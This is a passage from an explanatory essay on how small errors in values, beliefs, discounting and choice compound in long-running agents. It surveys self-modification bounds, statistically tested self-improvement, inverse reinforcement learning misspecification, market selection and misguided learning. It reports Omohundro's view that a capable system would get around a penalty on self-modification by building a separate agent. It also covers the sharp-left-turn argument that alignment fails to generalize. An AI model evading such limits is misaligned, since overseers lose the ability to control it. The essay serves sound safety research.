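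Game theorists had studied the same distinction years earlier. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) compares two ways of calling a strategy nearly optimal. One, which goes back to Roy Radner's 1980 work, involves discounting any possible gain from a better choice back to the start of the game before comparing it with ε. The other involves comparing the gain with ε at the moment of the choice. The two agree when ε is 0 or there is no discounting, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

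In one of their examples, a single player decides in every period whether to continue, for a payoff of 0, or stop, for a payoff of −1. Continuing forever is best. With a discount factor of 0.99, a plan to stop in period 459 loses only 0.0099 when judged from the start, so it counts as nearly optimal for ε = 0.01. Judged in period 459, stopping loses the full 1. A smaller ε only moves the stop to a later period.

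This player never modifies itself, but its strategy contains a bad instruction for a late period. The same is possible in the model of Everitt and colleagues, who prove that every self-modifying policy has a fixed counterpart that makes the same moves in the world and has the same value. The counterpart of the numbered policies is a single program with the rule "heat the building for 917 hours, then stop". If we judge this program only from step 1, it loses exactly as much as the agent that rewrites itself.

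So the claim that only self-modifying agents deteriorate compares agents under different standards, since an agent that can't modify itself has to choose well in every history, while a self-modifying agent has to do so only once.

There is still a good reason to treat them differently. Suppose engineers test the original heating program in thousands of simulated situations and find that its choices are always within 0.01 of the best. If the program can't change, these tests also cover hour 918, because the same program will be choosing then. If it can change itself, a program the engineers never tested may be choosing by then. Only the original's choice of a successor limits how bad that later program can be, and the original gives little weight to distant events when it makes that choice.

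This might happen without any odd behaviour if a planner looks only a limited time ahead. Suppose the heating program looks 917 hours ahead and ignores everything later, which loses it at most 0.0099 as measured from the start. If it makes a new plan every hour, the period it ignores always starts 917 hours away, so its worst-case loss stays the same at every step. But it may instead replace itself with a simple timetable for the next 917 hours. Because it ignores everything after that, it rates a timetable that ends with sensible instructions the same as one that ends with none.

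The length of the task also matters. With γ = 0.99, the permitted loss grows only 2.7-fold over the first 100 steps. Mailath and colleagues also prove that in a game with a fixed end and finitely many choices, the two standards coincide for deterministic strategies once ε is small enough. They can differ for every ε above 0 only if the game is endless.

### How likely the decline is

Theorem 7 proves that the standard permits a decline, but not how likely an agent is to choose one. Many of the successors whose loss is at most 0.01 may work well forever, and an agent with no reason to prefer a successor with a hidden failure might seldom pick one.

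Tětek and colleagues defend the worst-case approach by arguing that a powerful autonomous system should come with a formal guarantee, which an average can't provide. They also suspect that many realistic models of imperfect choice would show the same exponential growth in the long run, though perhaps more slowly. They don't expect limits on self-modification to help much over long periods, since an agent in a complex environment may reach almost any change through a series of small ones. They present these as intuitions that need checking, and propose a fully probabilistic analysis that could show how large a safety margin has to be.

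Tětek and colleagues doubt that awareness of its own imperfection would make an agent more careful about changing itself, at least in their model. The agent's reasoning about its own errors is part of its decision-making, so the allowance of ε already covers it. Awareness would help only if the agent could reason about its own limits more accurately than about everything else.

Another idea is to penalize self-modification. If the utility function deducted 0.02 for any change of policy, an agent whose choices are within 0.01 of the best would reject a change that brings no benefit. If the original policy also stayed within that margin in every history, the agent would keep it and the decline would never begin. But the penalty would block useful changes too, and Everitt and colleagues think it would be hard to exempt only those. Omohundro expects a capable system to treat such an aversion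 as a problem to solve. It could build a separate agent to do the modified computation, or run new code in a layer above its own program, leaving that program unchanged.

Part of the difficulty is defining what counts as a modification. Both formal models assume what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls a "dualistic" agent, which exists outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. A real program runs on a computer inside the building it controls. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that for such a program there may be no clear line between changing itself and changing the world, so a rule against self-modification might have no exact meaning.

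### How much of this is due to discounting?

In their slides, Tětek and colleagues attribute the effect to exponential discounting and call for alternatives. Discounting is necessary for the effect. If an agent gives equal weight to every step of a fixed-length task, a loss of δ at step 918 is still a loss of δ when measured from step 1, so the permitted loss stays at ε throughout.

This helps only if ε limits the total loss. Suppose the agent may fall short of the best possible result by at most 0.01 per step, on average, over 10,000 equally weighted steps. It may then lose 100 in total, so it could work perfectly for 9,900 steps and fail completely for the last 100.

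Hyperbolic discounting would slow the growth. With the constant of 0.1 from the earlier example, a loss at step 918 counts about 1/93 as much as an immediate one, compared with 1/10,000 under exponential discounting at 0.99. But hyperbolic discounting adds another problem, because the agent wants to revise its own plans.

Discounting also isn't enough to cause the decline. A perfect chooser with the same discount factor doesn't decline, and neither does an imperfect one that must meet the standard again in every history it reaches. The second case is more useful to designers, who can't make an agent perfect but may be able to test it more than once.

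### Testing each successor

Later theories of self-improvement include such repeated tests. They all start from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it proves that the rewrite is beneficial. These proofs are rarely available in practice, so newer proposals rely on statistical evidence.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, consider an agent with a fixed language model and a "harness" of prompts, code and tools that it can rewrite. Each proposed change has to pass a test on a sample of users' tasks. It must improve results enough on tasks that the agent used to fail, without changing results on other tasks by much.

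Suppose the agent fails 30% of its tasks, and the rule allows scores on the rest to shift by 0.05 on average. If every shift is a loss, the overall score falls by 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Gains on the failed tasks must therefore raise the overall score by more than 0.035, plus a margin for measurement error. Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the guaranteed gains from all adopted changes add up, even though each change depends on the ones before it. Once a change is adopted, the tested agent becomes the reference for the next test, whereas in Theorem 7 the standard applies only to the original agent.

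This rule may stop improvement early. When the agent fails only 5% of its tasks, the rule has to allow for a possible loss of 0.0475, so it can no longer confirm an improvement once the average score reaches about 0.95 out of 1. Measurement error lowers this ceiling further. Measuring each candidate's actual losses on the other tasks can raise the ceiling, but confirming smaller gains may take more testing.

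Repeated testing also makes the agent more likely to accept a useless change by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, and the agent tries 100 of them, the probability that at least one passes is over 99%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a single error budget for the agent's whole life. For example, the first test might get a 2.5% chance of error, the next 1.25%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, provided that each test is valid given what came before. Later changes need stronger evidence, so the agent will reject some real improvements. The paper's short demonstration shows that the procedure can run, but it doesn't check the error rate over a long series of changes.

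Testing the agent at each change would stop the numbered policies of Tětek and colleagues, because policy 918 performs badly from its first hour. It could still miss the fixed program that works for 917 hours and then stops. That program would pass any test shorter than that when the agent installs it, and wouldn't be tested again because it never changes. To catch it, people would have to keep testing the agent while it runs, even if it hasn't changed.

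The outcome also depends on what the test measures. Cai and colleagues assume a fixed reward that correctly scores each task. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that adopt only verified changes. It shows that if the test uses a proxy for what people want, the true score can fall even when the agent never modifies its goals.

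## What happens when several of these errors occur together?

A real agent is likely to have all four errors at once. The heating program may give hours slightly wrong scores, predict the weather inaccurately, look too few steps ahead and choose imperfectly. In the simplest case, the losses from these errors add up. But one error can also offset or cause another, and an error that causes the same loss at every step can still ruin an agent that competes with others for resources.

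### Adding up the losses

Tětek and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that the expected value loss at time t of an agent with several of these errors is at most the sum of the four separate limits. The proof starts from a perfect agent, introduces one error at a time, and adds up the value lost at each stage. The table shows the separate limits in the running example, where the attainable value is 100.

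| Error | Limit on the value loss | Loss out of 100 | Effect of a longer horizon on the share of value at risk | Depends on t? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values off by 0.01 per step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 | None | No |
| Beliefs off by 0.01 per step | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 | Rises in proportion at first, then levels off near 100% | No |
| Discount factor of 0.98 where γ* = 0.99 | (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1−γ*), with γᵏ = 1/2 | 41.7 | None, if the agent's own horizon lengthens in proportion | No |
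| First choice within 0.01 of the best | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 1 at step 460, 100 from step 918 | Starts lower and grows more slowly | Yes |

A belief error of 0.01 accounts for almost the whole 100 by itself, so the sum is not very informative in that case. Suppose instead that beliefs are off by only 0.0001, the discount factor is right, and the other two errors are as in the table. Values and beliefs then contribute about 2 each at every step. Imperfect choice adds almost nothing at step 1, but its contribution grows and eventually makes up most of the sum, which reaches about 5 at step 460, 15 at step 700 and 100 at step 914.

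If the agent chooses perfectly, the sum is the same at every step and limits the loss in practically every history, not just on average. For an agent that can't modify itself, the theorem replaces the growing term with a constant ε. This substitution is valid only if the agent meets the standard in every history, not just at step 1.

Tětek and colleagues also show that, if γ is at least 1/2, the sum of the four limits is at most eight times the largest possible loss. This is because the largest limit is at least a quarter of the sum, and an agent with only that error can lose at least half of its limit. Since the argument relies on an agent with only one error, it doesn't show how far the losses from several errors add up.

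The losses from separate errors can add up almost completely. Suppose the program has to decide on a boiler overhaul with a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99, and every score is also off by 0.01 in favour of skipping it. In the worst case it loses about 43.0, compared with 41.7 for the discount factor alone. This is slightly more than the published theorem's limit of 42.7, which is 41.7 for the discount error plus 1 for the value error. The theorem calculates the value term with the agent's own discount factor, but the loss is measured with the intended factor, which gives later steps more weight. Using the intended factor for the value and belief terms corrects the theorem and raises the limit to 43.7.

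### A short horizon can offset a poor model

Tětek and colleagues point out that lowering an agent's discount factor can sometimes improve its guarantee, because a shorter horizon gives prediction errors fewer steps to build up. With a belief error of 0.01 and the intended discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 99.5. If the agent plans with 0.978 instead, the belief term drops to 28 and the discounting term rises to 46, for a sum of 74. That sum is too low for the reason given earlier, but a stricter calculation still lowers the limit to about 81, at a discount factor of 0.974.

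The year before the work on shallow planning, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had studied this trade-off for agents that learn their model from data. Their agent estimates the probabilities of the next state from n observations of each action in each state. It then follows the plan that is best in this estimated model for a planning discount factor γ, while its designers judge the result by γ*. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them exactly, Theorem 2 limits the loss to

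(γ* − γ)/((1−γ*)(1−γ)) + 2c/(1−γ)², where c = √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

Here S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. N is the number of policies that could be best at γ, and δ is the probability that the limit fails.

The term on the left is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor. It equals 1/(1−γ*) − 1/(1−γ), the difference between the two effective horizons, which is 50 for γ = 0.98 and 90 for γ = 0.9. It falls to 0 as γ approaches γ*.

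The term on the right is the loss caused by the inaccurate model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon, like the error in the simulation lemma, and shrinks as the agent collects more data. It also grows with N because of overfitting. As with random errors in values, an agent that picks the best of many candidates tends to pick one that it overrates, and this gets worse as the number of candidates rises.

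The number of candidate policies depends on the discount factor, γ. Jiang and colleagues fix the scores and count the policies that would be best under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, provided that no two actions tie for the highest immediate score in any state. The set never shrinks as γ rises. With S states and A actions, it contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies when γ is close to 1, as long as the highest score isn't available in every state. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

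A rough calculation shows how the two terms balance. If we fix N at 1,024 and write H for the planning horizon, the limit when γ* = 0.99 is 100 − H + 2cH², which is lowest at H = 1/(4c). Because c is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data doubles the best horizon, until it reaches the intended one. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 observations of every action in every state, the best H is about 10, but the limit is still 95 out of 100. The formula therefore explains the direction of the effect but is far too loose for choosing a discount factor.

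The experiments show the effect with much less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action leads to one of 5 possible next states. For each problem, they created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), with 10 random actions per trajectory. The smallest datasets average 2.5 observations of each action in each state, and the largest average 25. The agent estimated probabilities and scores from the data and planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. Jiang and colleagues judged all the plans at a discount factor of 0.99.

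On average, the best planning discount factor was between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. The best factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every problem. In a related test, as the planning discount factor rose, plans scored better and better in the estimated model, but their performance in the true problem improved and then declined.

No single discount factor was best for all amounts of data, since values such as 0.3 did relatively badly with many trajectories and 0.99 did badly with few. A designer can choose the factor by cross-validation, which here means building a model from two thirds of the data, planning with it, and scoring the plan in a model built from the remaining third. On 10,000 random problems, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed value at every dataset size. Jiang and colleagues warn that the scores are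 biased, because even a model whose probabilities are right on average can give the wrong value for a plan.

A short horizon can also offset imperfect choice of actions. In another experiment, the planner had an exact simulator of a rover that searches a map for valuable rocks, but could try only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures before each move. Although tasks usually took hundreds of steps, the planner did best at an intermediate depth, within a range of 20 steps. The best depth increased with the number of simulated futures.

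Random problems favour short horizons because each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so few early choices have lasting consequences. In the overhaul example, by contrast, a planner with a discount factor of 0.6 would always let the boiler fail, and its loss would be 41 even if it had little data and a poor model. Shortening the horizon therefore helps when the model is unreliable and the agent can recover from its mistakes.

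### When the agent can't see the whole state

Lefebvre and Durand extended this work to partial observability, where an agent sees only part of the state. They split the loss into a part caused by the short horizon and a part caused by the inaccurate model. Both parts are smaller when actions have little effect on the next state and when states differ little in value.

Hiding part of the state tends to reduce both quantities. If an agent can't tell several states apart, it learns only the average over those states from an observation, so an action never affects the next observation more than it affects the underlying state. Differences in value usually shrink too, but in the experiments they sometimes grew at high discount factors.

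Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups. The agent saw only which group it was in. The Blackwell discount factor, above which a longer horizon no longer changes the best policy, fell as the number of groups fell. With a single group, an agent that looked only at the next reward lost nothing by doing so.

The loss from short-sightedness shrinks partly because the agent is compared with the best policy that sees as little as it does and remembers nothing, and such a policy has less to gain from foresight. A policy that used the whole history could recover some of the hidden information, so the smaller loss doesn't mean that the agent did well.

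They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with random noise added to the sensors. They used five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and tested ten agents for each combination of factor and noise level. Without noise, the longest horizon (a factor of 0.98) gave the best results. With moderate noise, some shorter horizons did better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task at any horizon.

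### How an error in discounting or beliefs becomes an error in values

Theorem 14 takes the size of each error as given, as if an error in discounting didn't affect the agent's values. That assumption fails when a program learns its values by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function, which is a utility function that scores single steps, from people's behaviour. To do so, it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's choices follow from their rewards. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better actions more often. Both also require assumptions about how people discount the future and what effects their actions have.

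Suppose a caretaker can restart the boiler directly, which is worth 1 to her, or run a two-hour test cycle first, which is worth nothing. She always restarts it directly. Her discount factor is 0.98, but the program that watches her assumes 0.99. Both reward functions in the table fit her behavior.

| Reward function | Direct restart | Test cycle, first hour | Test cycle, second hour | Value of test cycle at 0.99 | Value of test cycle at 0.98 |
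|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caretaker's own | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An alternative | 1 | 990 | −1,000 | 0 | 10 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty in the second hour cancels the reward in the first, so both functions predict a direct restart. At the caretaker's actual discount factor, the penalty counts for only 980, and the alternative function makes the test cycle ten times as valuable as the direct restart. If the program settles on the alternative, it will wrongly rank the test cycle above the direct restart when it plans with the correct discount factor. The large numbers aren't essential, because dividing the second row by 1,000 changes none of the choices of an agent that always picks the best option.

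The alternative comes from the caretaker's rewards by potential shaping. This means assigning a number Φ to every state and changing the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 1,000 halfway through the test cycle and 0 everywhere else. After discounting, the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained from Φ on entering it. Only the Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every policy. Potential shaping therefore leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged at the discount factor γ, and a program that assumes this γ cannot detect the shaping from any amount of observed behaviour. At any other discount factor, the gains and losses no longer cancel.

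*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) generalised this. Its Theorem 3.7 applies to any behavioural model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, which includes the standard ones. A program that assumes the wrong discount factor can't guarantee that the reward function it learns has the same best policies as the true one, unless actions in the environment don't affect the next state. Skalse and Abate added that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to a similar ranking of policies, but left this case for later work.

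*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how differently two reward functions rank policies. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite ones, and close to 0.5 for almost all pairs of reward functions. Theorem 4 shows that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the learned and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. An inverse reinforcement learning program might therefore learn a reward function that has almost nothing to do with the true one.

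Theorem 5 gives the same result for a wrong model of the effects of actions. Suppose a valve setting leads to a warm or a cold room, the program puts the chance of each at 50%, and the caretaker prefers this setting to an alternative worth 0. She may value both outcomes at 1, or she may value a warm room at 101 and a cold one at −99. The program can't distinguish these cases, because the average is 1 in both. If the true chance of a warm room is 49%, so that the program's belief is off by 0.01, the average is still 1 in the first case but −1 in the second, which makes the setting worse than the alternative.

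People's imperfect choices can cause the same trouble. Theorem 3 in the 2024 paper shows that even tiny deviations from the predicted behaviour rule out a useful guarantee for behavioural models in which a small change in rewards causes only a small change in behaviour. However, a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality can learn the right ranking even if it is wrong about how consistently people pick better actions.

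These are worst-case results that allow the true reward function to be almost anything. Skalse and Abate note that a program might avoid the problem by considering only a restricted set of reward functions, with no pairs that look alike at one discount factor and differ at another. Their 2023 paper gives the example of functions that reward a single transition between states. A wrong discount factor is harmless in that case only because it doesn't affect which policies are best. Designers would also have to be sure that the set contains what people want.

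Experimental results are more encouraging than the theorems. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the learned reward, and more accurate models led to smaller ones. But people tend to discount hyperbolically, so programs that assume exponential discounting start with the wrong kind of discounting, not just a slightly wrong constant.

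A small error in discounting or beliefs thus doesn't guarantee a small ε in the limit for values, 2ε/(1−γ).

### Constant errors under competition

So far, each agent has acted alone. When agents trade with one another, a small, constant error can make an agent lose a growing share of its resources. Economists study this as market selection, the idea that markets shift wealth from people with wrong beliefs to people with accurate ones. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2011) traces the idea to Milton Friedman.

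*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows the mechanism for investors who follow fixed rules. Suppose two traders bet all their wealth every day on whether the next day will be warm, mild or cold. The true probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Trader A divides its wealth in these proportions, while trader B uses 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11. Both pay the same prices, so prices cancel out when we compare them. After a warm day, A's wealth relative to B's has risen by a factor of 0.70/0.69. After a cold day, it has changed by a factor of 0.10/0.11. The average change in the logarithm is

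D = 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.69) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.20) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.11) ≈ 0.00054

This is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, of B's beliefs from the truth, and it is positive for any wrong belief. B wins on cold days, but its wealth relative to A's halves about every 1,280 days on average.

Real traders also decide how much to save. Sandroni (2000) showed in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that when traders choose their own savings and share the same discount factor, those with the most accurate beliefs end up richest. The paper starts from an earlier result for traders who all save in the same way. Among them, those who maximize the expected logarithm of the next outcome end up with all the wealth. If nobody does that, the richest traders needn't have the most accurate beliefs.

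Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, also let discount factors differ. If the probabilities stay the same from step to step, each trader has a survival index of

ln γ − D

A trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes, meaning its share of total consumption shrinks towards zero. The index doesn't include the utility function.

The explanation starts from a Pareto-optimal allocation, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. We multiply each trader's marginal utility, which is what one more unit of consumption would add to its utility, by γᵗ and by the probability the trader had assigned in advance to everything that has happened. The ratio between any two traders' products stays fixed, since otherwise both could gain from a trade.

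The discount factor and the probability shrink faster for the trader with the lower index, so its marginal utility has to rise without limit relative to the other trader's. Total resources are limited, which keeps the other trader's marginal utility from falling to zero. The lower-index trader's marginal utility must therefore go to infinity, which happens only if its consumption goes to zero. The argument's only assumption about preferences is that the first small amounts of consumption are extremely valuable to every trader.

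The table compares four traders. The last column assumes that utility is the logarithm of consumption. Other utility functions can speed up or slow down the decline, but they don't change which traders vanish.

| Trader | Survival index | Steps for its consumption to halve relative to the top trader |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, accurate beliefs | −0.0101 | – |
| γ = 0.99, weather probabilities off by 0.01 | −0.0106 | 1,280 |
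| γ = 0.98, accurate beliefs | −0.0202 | 68 |
| γ = 0.99, believes that a 1% risk of a burst boiler is one in a million | −0.0922 | 8 |

Both wrong beliefs in the table have a total variation error of about 0.01, but the error about the rare event lowers the index about 150 times as much as the other does. The trader who ignores the boiler gains about 1% on the others at each step without a burst, and may look like the best of the four for a long time. At the first burst, its consumption relative to the top trader's falls by a factor of 10,000.

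Impatience and inaccuracy add up in the index, so a trader can offset more of one with less of the other. A trader with γ = 0.99 whose weather probabilities are off by 0.04 still outlasts a perfectly accurate trader with γ = 0.98.

The result depends on several conditions besides limited resources:

- Traders must be able to bet on every possible event. Blume and Easley show that otherwise wrong beliefs may survive, and that utility functions can then matter.
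- The population must stay the same. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new people keep entering the market, and selection fails. Those who were right in the past hold the wealth and set the prices, while people with more accurate beliefs about the present have yet to become rich.
- People must care about their own consumption and not compare it with a standard. Muraviev studies traders who judge what they have by such a standard, and finds that this habit affects survival through their willingness to take risks. Even so, the results largely support market selection.
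- A trader that shares the highest index with others may still vanish. Blume and Easley later showed that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

Wealth is a poor measure of alignment, however. An agent's utility function does not affect its survival index, so market selection does not remove errors in values. Among equally accurate agents, selection also always favours the more patient. If the designers intend a discount factor of 0.98, a misaligned agent with 0.99 will outlast every equally accurate agent that discounts as intended.

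Losing wealth doesn't always indicate a mistake, either. The trader with γ = 0.98 prefers earlier consumption and gives up later consumption to get it. By its own discount factor, its value loss is zero throughout, although its share of resources shrinks exponentially. The trader with wrong weather probabilities does make a mistake, the same one at every step. As with the boiler that wears out, the value loss from each step can stay small relative to what the agent has left, while what it has left keeps shrinking.

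## Which of these errors does experience correct?

The limits on wrong beliefs and wrong values assume that the error stays the same size, but an agent that runs for years may correct some errors from what it observes. If the heating program predicts a mild night and the night is freezing, the thermometer readings show that the prediction was wrong. If the program scores an hour of hard running 0.01 too high, the room temperatures and the gas bill still match its predictions, so no reading reveals the error. Readings don't reveal a wrong discount factor either. With a factor of 0.98, the program skips the boiler overhaul, the boiler fails 35 hours later as predicted, and the program would make the same choice again.

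### The claim that only beliefs meet contrary evidence

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that training corrects an AI system's faulty beliefs but can leave faulty values in place. When a system forms beliefs in a faulty way, its predictions fail, and training adjusts the faulty part. These adjustments all push towards the same result because there is only one world to predict. But many utility functions fit the same training examples, so nothing in training corrects one that matches the designers' intentions only on those examples. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities will generalize further than alignment, so a system may stay competent in unfamiliar situations while no longer pursuing what its designers intended. The essay doesn't mention discounting, but the argument also applies to it, because a discount factor makes no predictions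 that could fail.

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants. It gave people enough reasoning ability to reach the Moon, but not a lasting commitment to having as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception. Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* makes a similar prediction about AI and calls the moment when capabilities outrun alignment a "sharp left turn".

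Quintin Pope replies in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human jump in abilities had causes specific to evolution, so it is a poor guide to AI training. Another reply is that values also depend on the world model. A program can't aim at comfortable rooms without some concept of comfort, and a better world model may improve that concept as well as the program's predictions. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also covers the opposite thesis, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems.

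These replies concern how well values learned in training carry over to new situations. They don't identify an observation that would show an agent, by its own standards, that its values are wrong. The other half of the claim, that experience corrects wrong beliefs, is easier to test.

### When beliefs converge to the truth

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observation was under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the heating program starts undecided between the two traders' sets of weather probabilities, one correct and one slightly wrong. The odds then shift as the traders' relative wealth did, and on average they reach 100 to 1 in favour of the correct set after about 8,500 hours, or just under a year.

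Some errors do too much damage before experience can correct them. If the program is undecided between a burst risk of 1% per hour and one in a million per hour, a single burst would make it almost certain that the higher figure is right, but would also destroy the boiler. MIRI's essay similarly argues that people can't learn from a mistake with powerful AI if it kills them.

Bayes' rule also moves probability only among the hypotheses the agent started with. Suppose the true chance of a warm hour is 0.70, but the program considers only 0.60 and 0.75. Measured by relative entropy, 0.75 is closer to the truth (0.006 against 0.022), so the program becomes almost certain of 0.75, and its estimate stays 0.05 too high however many hours it observes. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version of this result, in which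 probability concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth.

Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that beliefs may never settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. For example, suppose the true chance of a warm hour is 0.5 and the program considers only 0.4 and 0.6. Each warm hour multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each hour that isn't warm divides them by 1.5. The program swings forever between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

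An agent's actions influence what it observes, so its choices can determine which hypothesis fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study combinations of belief and behaviour in which the behaviour is the best one given the belief, and the belief fits the results of that behaviour as well as any available hypothesis can. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such a combination.

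In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises each student after a first test and then sees the result of a second. Scores are pure luck, so students who did badly tend to improve and students who did well tend to fall back, whatever the instructor says. She doesn't account for this and attributes every change to her praise or criticism. Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution, and criticising an above-average student damages her reputation by 1.8 times the student's score. If she starts by praising everyone above average and criticising the rest, criticism seems to add 0.8 points and praise seems to take away 0.8, so she begins to criticise some good students too. Her beliefs and behaviour are consistent with each other only when she criticises about 84% of the class, at which point praise seems to take away 1.5 points. Teaching more classes won't correct her,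 because the results will keep matching her beliefs.

### Learning that leads away from the truth

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, describe an agent whose choices get worse as it learns. The agent is certain of one false thing, usually its own ability, and uses its experience to learn about something else. In one version of the model, average output is

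a + φ − L(e − φ)

Here a is the agent's ability, φ is an unknown feature of the world, and e is an action that should match φ. L is the loss from a mismatch.

In the heating example, let output be comfort on an open-ended scale, a the power of the boiler, φ how well the building holds heat, and e a valve setting. Suppose a and φ are both 0, but the program is certain that a is 1. Each unit of mismatch between e and φ lowers comfort by about 0.8. The program starts with the right setting, 0, expects a comfort of 1 and gets 0. Since it has ruled out a weak boiler, it concludes that the building is leaky. A φ of −0.56 would explain the result, because the leaks would account for 0.56 of the missing comfort and the valve setting, which would be wrong for that φ, would account for the other 0.44.

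The program then changes the setting to −0.56 and predicts a comfort of 0.44. But the old setting was right, so comfort drops to −0.44, and the program again raises its estimate of how leaky the building is. The table is for a program that waits long enough between changes to learn the new average.

| Changes of setting | Believed φ and setting | Expected comfort | Actual comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
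| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| 2 | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| 10 | −3.46 | −2.46 | −2.77 |
| 20 | −4.53 | −3.53 | −3.62 |
| Limit | −5 | −4 | −4 |

In the limit, the comfort the program predicts equals the comfort it gets, so observations no longer contradict its belief, even though it loses 4 units at every step. Heidhues and colleagues prove that such an agent even passes a statistical test that compares the random variation it infers with the true variation. If the program had been unable to change the setting, its belief would have stopped at −0.56 and comfort would have stayed at 0.

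The program ends up further from the right setting when that setting matters more. Raising the mismatch penalty from 0.5 to 0.9 per unit moves the value where φ settles from −2 to −10 and increases the loss from 1 to 9.

An underconfident agent does much better. If the program's estimate of a is −1, it gets more comfort than it predicted, infers that the building holds heat well, and raises the setting. This lowers comfort and moves its estimate of φ back towards the true value. The estimate settles at 0.56, with a loss of 0.44. Heidhues and colleagues prove that for this kind of output an underconfident agent never loses more than the size of its original error. Overconfidence is harmless in the long run if a and φ affect output only in combination, for instance through their sum, because the agent's second error then cancels its first.

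*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* found that letting biased participants experiment and gather new information didn't help them, and in some cases made them worse off.

The loss in this model grows over time towards a limit proportional to the original error. With a mismatch cost of 0.8, an overconfidence of 0.01 eventually leads to a loss of 0.04. The loss from a small error therefore stays fairly small unless the mismatch cost is too close to 1.

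### Agents that learn from one another

A small error can do far more damage when agents learn mainly by watching each other. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies a large population that wants to know some fact, such as the quality of a new product. Each person gets one private hint at the start, then repeatedly chooses whether to buy and learns only from other people's choices.

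Suppose a product's quality lies between 0 and 1, and people buy it if their taste for it plus the quality they believe it has exceeds 1. Tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if everyone believes that the quality is 0.9, 90% buy. But everyone thinks that tastes vary slightly less than they do, with a total variation error of about 0.01, and so expects 90.4% to buy. When only 90% do, people lower their estimate of the quality to 0.896. In the next round 89.6% buy, which is again fewer than expected, and the estimate falls further. It reaches 0.70 after 70 rounds and 0.503 after 500. If the true quality is 0.1, the estimate rises towards 0.5 in the same way.

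This example uses the paper's simplification that everyone sees the whole population's choices. The result is the same in the full model, where each person meets one other person per round. For any quality, there are arbitrarily small misperceptions that make almost everyone certain of it, whatever the true quality is (Theorem 1).

Frick and colleagues contrast this with a lone learner who misreads signals from the world. If the misreading is small enough, the learner's final belief is close to the truth, because the signals keep depending on the truth. The same holds in the overconfidence model, where φ affects output at every step. In the population, choices depend on the product's quality only through people's beliefs about it, so once the early hints lose their influence, nothing keeps those beliefs close to the truth.

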